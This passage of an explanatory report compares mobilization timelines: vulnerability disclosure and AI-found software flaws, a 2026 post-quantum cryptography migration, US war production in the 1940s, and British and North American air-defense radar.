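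The DNS and Spectre cases don't fit the arithmetic well. CERT contacted about 150 makers about the DNS flaw, and it stayed secret for the full 14 weeks until the patch, while the Spectre embargo broke down even though far fewer people were told. Spectre's embargo plausibly failed because it was long, and Manion said that a case of that magnitude was unlikely to stay secret through a long embargo. The number of insiders may also matter less than how carefully the coordinator manages them. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organizations that CERT had told in private.

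### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

The DNS flaw and Spectre each required many companies to work on one problem or a few related ones. By late 2026, AI models were finding thousands of flaws, and someone has to check and repair each one.

Anthropic, an AI company, started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give software companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so that they can search important software for flaws. Anthropic also does its own searches of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It reports flaws to the maintainers, who are often a few volunteers, and publishes the running totals in a ledger.

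VulnCheck, a security firm, has followed the ledger critically. The September totals below come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Most of the November totals come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), but that month's count of reported but unfixed flaws comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

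| Entry in Anthropic's ledger | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months the total number of findings grew by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15. Most of the findings had never reached maintainers, so the 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings don't mean that maintainers ignored more than 99 percent of the flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws but that people had been able to review only about 6,000, and it described this human review as the company's bottleneck. A fairer measure counts only the flaws that maintainers had received. The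 share of those marked as fixed fell from about 9 percent in September to 4 percent in November.

Maintainers have reason to be careful with the reports. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of its findings turn out to be real, but VulnCheck questions that figure. It points out that the maintainers of curl, which a very large number of other programs use to transfer data, refused to classify 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. Part of the difference might come from reports of real bugs that don't affect security. But volunteers have to read those reports too, and VulnCheck complains that Anthropic's new scanning service for open-source projects shifts even more of the checking onto maintainers.

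The ledger probably understates the repair effort. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out anything that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Software makers usually publish such an entry when a fix is ready, so some repairs are probably missing from the ledger.

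VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442. That is reassuring about the backlog so far, although attackers may have used others without anyone noticing. The totals can't be compared with Faber's weekly figures from 2008 because they don't show how long each fix took to write or how many users installed it.

Better AI models may also weaken the embargo. Anthropic reports that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding known vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. If several organizations have models that good, one can find a flaw that another has reported privately and is waiting for a maintainer to fix. An embargo used to depend mostly on people keeping a secret, but secrecy doesn't stop someone else from finding the same flaw independently. This is a reason to fix the most serious flaws quickly, even if attackers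 never target most of the backlog.

### The post-quantum migration

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Because the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, the remedy is to replace the affected algorithms wherever people use them, rather than to correct a line of code.

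The likely replacements already exist. Governments and companies have prepared for years for quantum computers, which could solve some of the mathematical problems that today's public-key cryptography relies on. Public-key cryptography is used mainly for key establishment, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or wrote a program. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published post-quantum standards for both, based on different mathematics. The two companies said that the new weaknesses do not affect these standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

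They withheld almost everything else, including the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and exactly when they made the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have also restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards meant to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

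Three days earlier, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House cyber office had said publicly that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but asked industry to upgrade quickly. The same day, the NSA advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which carry classified and other sensitive government information, to "immediately accelerate" the switch. In the same release, reproduced in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), the NSA also warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). In Paoletto's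 *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026), Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

Adversaries stockpile encrypted messages to read later, so new encryption protects only the messages sent after it is adopted. A bank that patched its DNS server the day before an attack was as safe as one that had patched in July, but if a ministry replaces its key-establishment method the day before an attacker learns to break the old one, the attacker can still read every message recorded before the change. Replacing digital signatures is less urgent in this respect, because an attacker can't retroactively forge a signature that someone checked years ago.

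Officials had set their schedules expecting the danger to develop much more slowly. The NSA estimated that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption*). In 2022 it aimed to finish the switch to post-quantum cryptography by 2035 (Nextgov, *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035*, 2022). President Trump's order of 22 June 2026 set earlier dates for the most important civilian federal systems but none for the rest (Federal Register, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives Google's target and the rule for new national security purchases.

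| Who has to switch | Date |
|---|---|
| National security systems, NSA's 2022 aim | 2035 |
| Most important civilian federal systems, digital signatures | End of 2031 |
| Most important civilian federal systems, key establishment | End of 2030 |
| Google's own systems | 2029 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems, new target | First half of 2027 |
| New purchases for national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |

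Anthropic and OpenAI described their earlier plans as "several years out", but they now aim to finish in less than seven months, and sooner for critical systems. AI companies have an easier job than most, because much of their software is recent and they already employ people who can change it. A government agency may have equipment that no one can update. The NSA advises organizations to begin with an inventory of where they use public-key cryptography. Taking inventory also delayed federal agencies in the Y2K repair. For systems that can't switch yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

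Nobody outside the circle can yet measure recognition time for this mobilization, because the companies have not disclosed the discovery dates. The build is largely complete because the standards existed before the warning. Almost all the remaining time is coverage time, during which engineers find and replace the old algorithms in equipment that other people own. By the official dates, coverage would take more than four years even for the most important civilian systems, compared with a few days or weeks for most machines in the DNS case. A DNS server could use the patch as soon as its owner installed it, but a secure connection can use a new algorithm only when the computers at both ends support it.

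The secrecy has caused some of the same trouble as in 2008. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told the public to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common kinds. The NSA's guidance lists methods to remove but contains no claim that anyone has broken them. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people panic when they lack solid information, that panic makes a major upgrade more expensive, and that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's cybersecurity agency, asked organizations with sensitive data to hurry but most others to take a "measured approach".

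The companies have a reasonable case for silence. A DNS administrator could install a patch on the day of the announcement, but most organizations would need years to replace their cryptography, so publishing the details now would help attackers long before it helped most defenders. Still, secrecy for that long is risky. The embargo on Spectre did not last seven months, and the companies themselves warn that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too.

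The replacement standards may not be permanent either. Days before the government's warning, Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematical case for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. The company found no practical way to break either one but said it was "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. Otto reported on 2 December that the NSA's push followed this research, and it was not clear until the companies' statement three days later that the newly announced weaknesses were unrelated to it. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that organizations should now aim for "crypto-agility", meaning they know where they use cryptography and can replace it without disrupting their business. An organization that builds this ability during the current switch would have much less work if it later had to replace ML-KEM too.

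## How long did the United States take to convert to war production?

A software maker can copy a finished fix for almost nothing, but a country that rearms has to make every tank and shell, and often has to build the factory first. In the popular account, American car plants switched to weapons within weeks of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, and American production soon overwhelmed Germany and Japan.

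Some of the dates fit this account. Carmakers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942. By July, about 95 percent of their industry was working on defense, according to *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute. Tank output grew sixfold between 1941 and 1942. But a factory that delivers tanks in 1942 has to be started earlier. The War Department had finished 57 percent of its new plant construction when the United States entered the war, according to another CSBA study, *Arsenal of Democracy* (Hacker 2025).

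The annual figures below come from Wanek. Spending figures for 1942 and later are planned amounts, and the last tank figure is the wartime total minus the figures for earlier years.

| Year | Military spending | Tanks built | Car industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | $3.6 billion | 331 | 3.7 million cars sold, 8% of workers on defense |
| 1941 | $17.8 billion | 4,052 | Government orders first cuts in car output |
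| 1942 | $50–55 billion planned | 24,997 | Civilian production ends in February |
| 1943 | About $80 billion planned | 29,497 | Four of 16 tank plants close |
| 1944–45 | $64.6 billion planned for 1945 | About 29,500 | Government plans return to civilian production |

Total munitions output peaked in late 1943 and early 1944, about two years after Pearl Harbor. But June 1940 is a better date for the decision to act at scale. That month, as France fell, the Army adopted a $6 billion program to equip 1.2 million soldiers and build factories that could equip four million. Output peaked more than three years later.

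If the Munich crisis of September 1938 was the first credible warning, recognition took 21 months, until June 1940. Build time was roughly 18 months, ending in late 1941, by which time the Army had at least one new ammunition plant of every essential type in operation. Coverage took about two more years, if we date it to late 1943, when general shortages had given way to shortages of particular items.

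### The head start

American planners remembered that mobilization had come too late in the First World War. The United States entered the war in April 1917, but its arms production would not have peaked until 1919 or 1920. The war ended in November 1918, and American troops fought largely with French and British weapons. In 1920 Congress therefore told the assistant secretary of war to plan how industry would mobilize next time.

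The resulting plans of 1930, 1933, 1936 and 1939 were thin. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, notes that the last had only 18 pages, plus annexes. All four assumed an "M-Day", a single date on which war would begin and a powerful new agency would take charge of the economy. The planners could not conceive of the country mobilizing before it was at war. They also left out the needs of allies and badly misjudged how much material the war would require. They estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in its first two years, but the real figure was nearly a million.

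President Franklin Roosevelt shelved the 1939 plan. Labor leaders, farm groups and many of his own officials opposed it, and critics called it a scheme to push the country into war and put soldiers in charge of the economy. Roosevelt also didn't want to hand so much power to one administrator.

The detailed work behind the plans was more useful. Officers listed about 1,200 items that would be hard to buy in a war and surveyed tens of thousands of plants to find out which could make them. More than 90 percent of the Army's wartime ordnance contracts went to firms from these surveys. Officials later estimated that their studies of how particular factories would make particular weapons had saved at least three months.

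In 1938 Congress also began to pay for "educational orders", small contracts that taught companies to make military products. Each company reviewed the design, suggested changes to make mass production easier, and got the tools it needed to test its methods. Nearly 300 companies took part. Winchester, which made the M1 rifle, estimated that its order had brought full production forward by a year. The program might have achieved more if Congress had not refused to fund such preparations at least four times in the 1920s and 1930s.

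British and French rearmament helped too. In 1938 the two countries ordered five times as many American aircraft as the United States did, and they paid for new factories to make products such as aircraft engines. American industry kept the expanded plants, but France gained little because the orders took around two years to fill, and manufacturers had delivered only a fraction of the aircraft when Germany invaded in May 1940.

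### Government money for private factories

After the fall of France, money was no longer the main constraint. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, said in July 1940 that "today we have all of the money and no time." That month the country could make only 12 tons of TNT a day. One wartime plant in West Virginia later averaged 125 tons a day.

Companies were reluctant to build such plants themselves. Many had lost money on factories they built for the First World War, and a new war might end soon or never reach the United States. To encourage them, Congress let firms deduct the cost of a defense plant from their taxable income over five years instead of 16. The owner of a $16 million plant could deduct $3.2 million a year instead of $1 million, and so recover more of the cost before the orders stopped. The proposal passed the Senate Finance Committee by one vote.

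The government owned the plants that were still too risky for private companies. It set up the Defense Plant Corporation on 22 August 1940 to finance factories and machinery, which private companies then ran. A company running one of these plants would not be left paying for an empty building after the war. The corporation put $1.53 billion into plants for the War Department, about half of it for projects with carmakers.

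The Army paid directly for most ammunition plants, spending around $3 billion on more than 60 of them by the end of 1942. It chose operators for their management skill, even if they had never made explosives, so Quaker Oats and Procter & Gamble were among the companies that filled bombs and shells. A shell-loading plant took nine months to build on average, while every British ordnance plant had taken at least a year.

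All this was at-risk investment on a national scale, since nobody knew in 1940 whether American soldiers would fight. Critics said the Army should use existing plants fully before it built new ones, but they stopped after Pearl Harbor, when even the new plants seemed too few. Germany had roughly followed the critics' approach, which produced more weapons quickly but left less room to expand production. Because the United States chose to build new plants early, it produced few weapons in 1941 and a great many in 1943.

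### From contract to volume production: the Detroit tank plant

The United States had almost no head start on tank production. The Army built 35 tanks between 1920 and 1935, with hand tools and to completely different designs. When German armor broke through in France, the Army had 28 tanks ready for combat. Only two of the educational orders had been for tanks, and according to Wanek neither did much good.

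The Army first turned to locomotive makers for tanks, since they were used to heavy machinery, but they built only a few machines at a time. William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who was helping to run the defense program, wanted mass production and asked K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler, to take on the work. The two men decided against using a car factory because a tank line needed a different layout and many more machine tools, and Knudsen was not yet willing to cut car production.

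Chrysler signed its contract in 1940, and construction of the Detroit Tank Arsenal began that September, paid for by the government. The plant was complete in April 1941, but making tanks there required 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 special fixtures. Keller recalled that Chrysler never had all the tools its schedule called for. The Army also scrapped the first tank design before work could begin, and Chrysler had barely started on the next model, the M3, when the Army declared it obsolete and replaced it with the M4 Sherman.

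In 1941 Roosevelt doubled the monthly targets to 2,000 medium and 800 light tanks. American factories made 2,591 medium and 1,461 light tanks that whole year. The Detroit plant was fully operational in early 1942, about a year and a half after construction began. That plant and a second large government plant, run by General Motors' Fisher Body division, made 35,371 tanks during the war, 40 percent of the American total.

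Even then, tank makers could not run their plants at full capacity. In November 1942 they had more than 10,000 tanks that still needed steel tracks. Within three years, the country went from a severe shortage of tank plants to a surplus. By 1943 its 16 plants could have built 7,705 tanks a month, but output peaked at about 4,000 because the Army no longer needed so many.

### Why 18 months was too short

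For most of the 1930s, the planners assumed that mobilization would take 18 months, and Knudsen kept to that figure during the war. Eighteen months from June 1940 is December 1941, when many plants were ready but had produced few weapons. The estimate looks much better if we count from Pearl Harbor, because production was close to its peak by mid-1943, but that count leaves out the 18 months of preparation before the attack.

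The Detroit plant suggests the estimate was reasonable for a single factory, but hundreds of factories needed the same tools and metals at once. In 1940 most American machine tools came from about 200 small firms that averaged fewer than 100 employees. These firms were slow to expand because they feared being left with unused capacity. A new tool took six to 12 months to arrive, and contractors often ordered theirs only after signing the main weapon contract. Some manufacturers made the shortage worse by hoarding tools they weren't using.

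The Defense Plant Corporation eased the problem by buying a pool of tools before any particular contractor needed them. It made its first large purchase, for $235 million, in May 1941, nearly a year after the defense program began. Its orders reached $1.36 billion in 1942.

Carmakers held on to their civilian business as long as they could, because sales had finally recovered from the Depression. Estimates of how much of their plant could make weapons ranged from 15 to 50 percent, with the industry's own figures near the low end. In April 1941 Knudsen persuaded them to cut output by about 20 percent from August. Because the cut was measured against a record year, it hardly reduced their sales. A rival agency then announced a 50 percent cut without consulting Knudsen's staff, and after a long argument the government settled on 43 percent.

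A Senate committee later noted that the carmakers changed their minds about converting their plants only after they could no longer build cars. Wanek finds no direct evidence that they deliberately misled anyone, and some of their objections were sound, as the tank plant shows. But the delay used up scarce metal. The industry had consumed 18 percent of the nation's steel in 1939, and it hurried to build more cars as cuts approached.

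Nobody below the president could settle such disputes. Gropman counts four mobilization agencies that failed before Pearl Harbor. The National Defense Advisory Commission, which Roosevelt revived in May 1940, had seven members, no chairman and no power to decide anything. Roosevelt had just called for 50,000 aircraft a year, but no one told the commission what kinds to build. Its successor, the Office of Production Management, had two heads, Knudsen and the labor leader Sidney Hillman. It had little control over civilian production until August 1941.

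In January 1942 Roosevelt created the War Production Board, which had much wider powers than its predecessors and ended civilian car production at its first meeting. Even so, its disputes with the armed services often went to the president until May 1943, when he set up the Office of War Mobilization to settle them.

The services also kept changing what they wanted. The Army's acting chief of ordnance complained that the program for most items had changed at least seven times in 15 months. Design changes caused further delay because each one could require new drawings, parts and tools. Ford had to make 372 changes to the original design of the B-24 bomber, which took 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling. It later limited the disruption by building aircraft in batches, with workers finishing a fixed number of one version while engineers prepared the line for the next.

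### Dividing up the steel, copper and aluminum

The government first tried to ration materials with priority ratings. A factory with an A-1 order could buy copper ahead of one with a lower rating. But each purchasing office wanted its own orders filled first, and soon too many orders were rated A-1. Officials added a higher grade, A-1-A, and when too many orders had that rating too, they divided the top grade into ten, from A-1-A to A-1-J. Then they added an AA grade above them all, and the system broke down.

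A rating determines which buyers are supplied first, but it doesn't limit how much they can order in total. Suppose that mills can supply 100 tons of copper and the Army, Navy and civilian factories hold top-rated orders for 60, 50 and 30 tons. The mills can't fill all 140 tons of orders, so a shell plant may get its brass while the plant that makes the fuzes gets nothing, which leaves the shells unusable.

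In 1942 the War Production Board asked manufacturers to report their needs directly to it every quarter, but this proved too cumbersome. Under the Controlled Materials Plan, which replaced that system in 1943, the board estimated the supply of steel, copper and aluminum and gave each of the armed services a fixed quantity. The services divided their shares among the manufacturers working for them. If 100 tons of copper were available, for example, the board might allot 45 to the Army, 35 to the Navy and 20 to civilian factories. An Army office that wanted more copper for shells would then have to take it from another Army program.

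The plan made total demand match supply and let the services choose among their own weapons. Wanek thinks it probably spared the car industry worse disruption. The plan cannot explain the 1942 jump in output because it came into use afterward. Hacker traces the idea to the mobilization plans of the 1930s, so the government might have been able to adopt it sooner.

### Business initiative or public money?

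The historian Arthur Herman gives business most of the credit. In a passage quoted by Hacker, he argues that mass production made America productive, rather than "the war or government dictates". There is good evidence that industrial skill mattered. Better methods cut the time to make an antiaircraft gun from 132 hours to 35, and after Pearl Harbor, carmakers shared patents and trade secrets with their competitors. Payment by results may also have helped. The American government paid its plant managers for each unit they produced, while Britain paid a fixed fee, and officials in both countries thought this partly explained the higher American output. The emphasis on output over cost also left room for profiteering.

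Gropman doubts that American war production was a miracle. The United States had abundant raw materials, a large skilled workforce and two oceans between its factories and enemy bombers. It also had a great deal of spare capacity, because the Depression had cut manufacturing output by a third, and five million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941. Gropman compares the wartime rise in industrial output to the peacetime growth of 1921 to 1925, and believes that better organization would have produced more weapons sooner and perhaps shortened the war. Paul Koistinen, whom he calls the most assertive critic of the official story, blames Roosevelt's way of running the government and the special interests of the military and industry.

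The United States invested $25 billion to $27 billion, mostly public money, in new production capacity. That was nearly three-quarters of the value of all American manufacturing plant and equipment in 1939. When the war ended, the federal government owned about a quarter of the manufacturing sector's capital.

The timing counts against the strongest version of Herman's view. Carmakers had the same engineers in 1940 as in 1942, but most companies did not convert until the government paid for new plants and banned the production of civilian cars. It seems that so many factories were open by 1942 because of public money, and that they ran so well because of business skill.

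It is harder to say how much of the delay was avoidable. Gropman also cites a reply to Koistinen by the historian Robert Cuff, who argues that Roosevelt had little room to act because industrialists could refuse to cooperate and much of the public opposed the war. As late as August 1941, the House of Representatives extended the draft by a single vote. Secretary of War Henry Stimson thought that in a capitalist country "you've got to let business make money out of the process". Cuff persuasively explains why Roosevelt did not impose a single powerful agency in 1939, but his argument is weaker on machine tools, which the government could have begun to stockpile in 1940 without asking the public to give anything up.

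### What would not recur

Despite the slow conversion, the Allies avoided defeat because Britain and the Soviet Union were already fighting and held out while American plants tooled up. American commanders also put off their largest campaigns until 1943 or later, but shortages still affected the earlier ones. For the invasion of North Africa in 1942, the Army chose to send a larger force with half its equipment rather than a smaller, fully equipped one.

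Hacker doubts that the United States would get so much time again. It now keeps a large professional force that could be in heavy combat almost immediately, and a major war could use up its precision weapons in days or weeks. An enemy could also reach American factories with missiles, sabotage or cyberattacks. Hacker cites an estimate by Govini, a defense software company, that 25 well-planned attacks could cripple much of the country's capacity to make advanced weapons.

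The American industrial base has also changed. In the late 1930s the United States made almost a third of the world's manufactured goods. In 2023 China produced more than 12 times as much steel as the United States. Modern weapons are also harder to make and depend on suppliers in many countries, so an ordinary factory could not switch to making them as easily as one could switch to bomb casings in the 1940s.

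Wanek is more hopeful about conversion, at least for simple products that the military needs in large numbers and for parts that established weapons makers can't produce fast enough. He supports a proposal in Congress for a reserve of civilian manufacturers who would prepare in peacetime, much as companies did under the educational orders. But he thinks the proposed $131 million is far too little to make a lasting difference. He also warns that stocks of critical materials are short. A 2023 assessment of the national stockpile found a shortfall of $14.83 billion across 88 materials.

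## Why was Britain's radar ready in time while North America's air defenses were overtaken by missiles?

Britain's prewar radar network helped it keep fighting in 1940, which helped give the United States time to convert its factories. Radar finds distant objects by sending out radio waves and picking up their echoes. In the 1950s the United States and Canada built a much larger network to defend against Soviet bombers. Most of it worked, but by the time its last control centers opened in 1963, the main danger came from missiles, which it could not stop.

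### From a death ray to a chain of stations

In the early 1930s, many leaders of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) believed that bombers would always get through. The RAF's exercises in the summer of 1934 seemed to support them. *Radar Contact!* (DeGering, 2018) reports that fighters failed to intercept half of the bombers even in daylight. Meanwhile, Germany was building up its air force, the Luftwaffe. In January 1935, the Air Ministry, which ran the RAF, convened a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard. The committee asked Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio researcher, whether radio waves could damage an aircraft or disable its crew. He answered that a "death ray" would not work but that radio echoes might show where an aircraft was.

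His team tested the idea on 26 February 1935 with existing equipment. A bomber flew up and down the beam of a BBC transmitter at Daventry, and a nearby receiver picked up the reflected signal out to about eight miles. Hugh Dowding, the officer in charge of RAF research, then released £12,300 according to DeGering, or £10,000 according to Bournemouth University's *After the Daventry Demonstration*. In May the team moved to Orford Ness, on the east coast. By late June they could detect a flying boat at 17 miles, and soon afterward their range reached 40 miles.

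Watson-Watt proposed a chain of coastal stations that September. In December the government approved £60,000 for the first five, before his team had built one. In September 1936 the first station, at Bawdsey, still had only one transmitter tower, and its first exercise with the RAF was a disaster. The RAF took over the station in March 1937, 15 months after the government approved the money. In exercises the next month, the station routinely plotted aircraft at 80 miles.

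Historians disagree about when the chain was complete. Lynch (2019), in *The Chain Home Early Warning Radar System*, says it was in continuous service from the spring of 1938 and had 20 stations by September 1939. DeGering says 29 stations began a constant watch in April 1939. Both put the total cost at about £10 million, more than 160 times the first grant for construction.

### How Chain Home found an aircraft

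The network, called Chain Home, did not sweep the sky with a narrow beam as most later radars did. Each transmitter sent short pulses of radio energy over a wide area, rather like a floodlight. An aircraft in that area reflected a little of the energy, and the echo appeared as a blip on a screen. The operator worked out the distance from the delay. Radio waves travel about 186,000 miles a second and have to go out and back, so the distance is

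*d* = 186,000 × *t* / 2,

where *t* is the delay in seconds. An echo that returned after 0.00129 seconds came from an aircraft 120 miles away. That was about the limit of the system's range, which Lynch says gave roughly 20 minutes of warning.

Each receiving station used two aerials at right angles to find the direction of an echo. The ratio of the echo's strength in one aerial to its strength in the other gave the bearing, according to Radar Pages' *The Chain Home radar system*, which reprints an engineer's account from 1985. The operator turned a dial until the blip disappeared and read the angle. She then switched to another set of aerials and repeated the process to find the height.

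Watson-Watt chose this design because he could build it from existing radio technology. A narrow beam would have given better bearings, but it needed short wavelengths at high power, which nobody in Britain could yet produce. Writers often credit him with the rule that engineers should deliver the third-best design, because the second best comes too late and the best never comes. He and the Air Ministry knew that Chain Home missed low-flying aircraft and needed very skilled operators, but they started building it and planned to fix the faults later.

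Radar Pages argues that if Britain had waited for better radar, it would have had no air defense system when the war began. It was answering Major Gregory Clark, an American officer who studied the system in 1997 and called its technology "a dead end technology with serious shortcomings". Clark was right that later radars used much shorter wavelengths, but the dates support Radar Pages. The first sets that displayed aircraft as if on a map, so that a controller could direct a fighter straight from the screen, went into service on 18 October 1940, when the main daylight battle was almost over.

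### How the Dowding system turned plots into interceptions

Radar could locate a bomber, but the RAF also needed a way to direct fighters to it. Tizard started working on this problem in August 1936 with trials at Biggin Hill airfield near London, seven months before the RAF had a working radar station.

His first method was to have the fighter fly at the same angle as the bomber to the line between them, on the same side of that line. If the bomber's course makes an angle of 50 degrees with the line, the fighter's course should too. The two courses and the line then form a triangle with two equal sides, so both aircraft have the same distance to fly to the point where their courses cross. A fighter as fast as the bomber will meet it there, and a faster one will get there first.

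When the bomber turned, the controller had to work out a new triangle while both aircraft kept moving. During one trial the station commander noticed an error in the fighter's calculated heading. He guessed a correction by eye, and the pilot made the interception. Tizard concluded that an experienced controller could do much of the work by judgment. The best controllers learned to manage four interceptions at once.

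Dowding, who now led Fighter Command, built the rest of the organization around these controllers. Each radar station reported aircraft positions to a "filter room" at his headquarters. Neighboring stations often detected the same raid, so the filter room's staff combined duplicate reports into a single track. They passed the track to the regional groups and to the smaller sectors within them, where plotters moved markers across large maps. The group commander decided which squadrons to send up, and a sector controller guided the pilots by radio until they could see the enemy.

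Britain owed much of its readiness to the First World War, when observers around London had reported German airships to a central map room every half minute. The work was also slow enough for people to do with maps and headsets. An RAF report of 1937 calculated that a sector needed one plot a minute for each raid, or four a minute for four raids. The US Army also had working radar by 1940, but American officers who visited Britain that year knew that their own service had only a few research sets, no network and no controllers.

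### Gaps in the system, and what radar contributed in 1940

Chain Home could not detect aircraft below about 1,000 feet, so the RAF added shorter towers with rotating aerials, called Chain Home Low, which detected aircraft at 500 feet. The stations also faced out to sea, so once a raid crossed the coast, the Observer Corps had to follow it by eye. Operators sometimes misjudged a raid's height or size. On 15 August 1940, operators in the north estimated that about 30 aircraft were coming, but fighter pilots found more than 100.

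The worst gap was at night, when a pilot could pass close to a bomber without seeing it. The Luftwaffe lost the daylight battle but adapted within weeks by bombing at night. From September to mid-November 1940, an average of 160 German bombers attacked London each night. The defense began to improve when the RAF put small radars in fast, heavily armed Beaufighters. According to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, the first squadron to succeed with this equipment shot down a bomber on 19 November.

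During the day, radar let the RAF defend Britain with fewer fighters than it would otherwise have needed. It had about 600 modern fighters against more than 1,400 German bombers and nearly 1,000 escorts. Without radar's early warning, it would have had to keep patrols in the air all day, wearing out its pilots and leaving many aircraft refueling when a raid arrived. Sholto Douglas, a senior RAF commander, thought that the Battle of Britain "might never have been won" without radar. Adolf Galland, one of Germany's leading fighter pilots, said that radar and fighter control gave the British "an extraordinary advantage".

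Neither man was a neutral witness, since Douglas was praising his own service and Galland was explaining a defeat. Lynch, more cautiously, thinks the Luftwaffe might have failed to break Britain even without Chain Home, but that the RAF would probably have lost more fighters on the ground and German bombers would have hit more cities. The RAF Museum asks whether the German commander Hermann Göring deserves some of the credit. On 15 August he doubted that attacking radar stations was worthwhile, because his bombers had not put one out of action, and the attacks soon stopped. Radar probably greatly reduced Britain's losses, but it is harder to show that Britain would have lost without it, and the tall steel towers might not have survived more persistent attacks.

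### The Soviet bomb and the SAGE computers

On 3 September 1949 an American aircraft landed in Alaska with radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test. American intelligence had thought the Soviet Union was about three years from a working bomb, according to a history by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that the Air Force asked MIT to set up in response. Soviet bombers could already reach the United States over the Arctic.

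In 1947 the Air Force had proposed a national network of 411 radar stations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Line in the Ice* (2004) says it would have cost $600 million, which defense officials thought too much. Defense Secretary James Forrestal was reluctant to spend heavily on radar that would "probably be obsolete in a few years", according to Weapons and Warfare, a history website. By 1950 the country had only Lashup, a stopgap network of 44 wartime radars around major cities.

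George Valley, an MIT physicist who advised the Air Force, visited one of its radar stations after the Soviet test and was appalled by the old equipment. He wrote a letter about his concerns on 8 November 1949, and by January he was leading a committee that met weekly. The Valley Committee found that the defenses were weakest at low altitude. Radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon, so a bomber could cross the Arctic at high altitude and then avoid detection by flying low for only the last tenth of its journey. To close this gap, the Air Force would need many radars, which in the prototype could be no more than 25 miles apart.

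So many radars would produce more reports than people could combine on a map, especially with faster aircraft. The committee therefore wanted a computer to do the work of Dowding's filter room and much of his controllers' work. Computer makers dismissed Valley as a crackpot, because no computer on the market could process data as it arrived. But another MIT group was building a computer that could, called Whirlwind, for a flight simulator, and its sponsor was about to stop funding it. In September 1950 Whirlwind received radar signals over a telephone line and displayed a passing aircraft on its screen.

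The result was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. Radars sent their data by telephone line to a control center, where a computer turned it into tracks. Operators picked out aircraft on a screen with a light-sensing "gun" and assigned fighters or missiles to them. The computer calculated a course to the target and kept updating it. Each computer was a pair of machines, so that one could take over from the other. Together they weighed 250 tons and used 49,000 vacuum tubes.

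Lincoln Laboratory had a small prototype working on Cape Cod by September 1953. In January 1954 the National Security Council, the president's main forum for defense policy, ordered the Air Force to install SAGE as fast as practicable. The first center opened in New Jersey on 1 July 1958, and the whole system was in place in 1963. The Computer History Museum (2017) puts its cost at $8 billion in 1964 dollars. Lincoln Laboratory says it cost more than the Manhattan Project.

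SAGE was slow partly because its engineers had to invent so much. Whirlwind's first memory failed about every two hours. In 1953 the team replaced it with tiny magnetic rings, which ran for two weeks between failures. The software was also larger than any program written before, and by 1956 about a thousand people at the Rand Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, were working on it.

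Early tests also gave mixed results. In the winter of 1955–56 the Air Force sent 50 aircraft against Boston and 62 fighters to intercept them, but only 24 of the fighters succeeded. By 1957 the prototype had a success rate of almost 100 percent, but only when there were no more attackers than it could handle, and an enemy planning a nuclear attack would have tried to send more.

### The DEW Line

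Fighters could do little if they learned of an attack only when the bombers reached the border. In the summer of 1952, a group of scientists at Lincoln Laboratory recommended a line of radar stations across the far north of the continent, which would give three to six hours of warning. They estimated that the Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line would cost about a third of a billion dollars to build and $100 million a year to run. They thought a crash project might have it working by the end of 1954.

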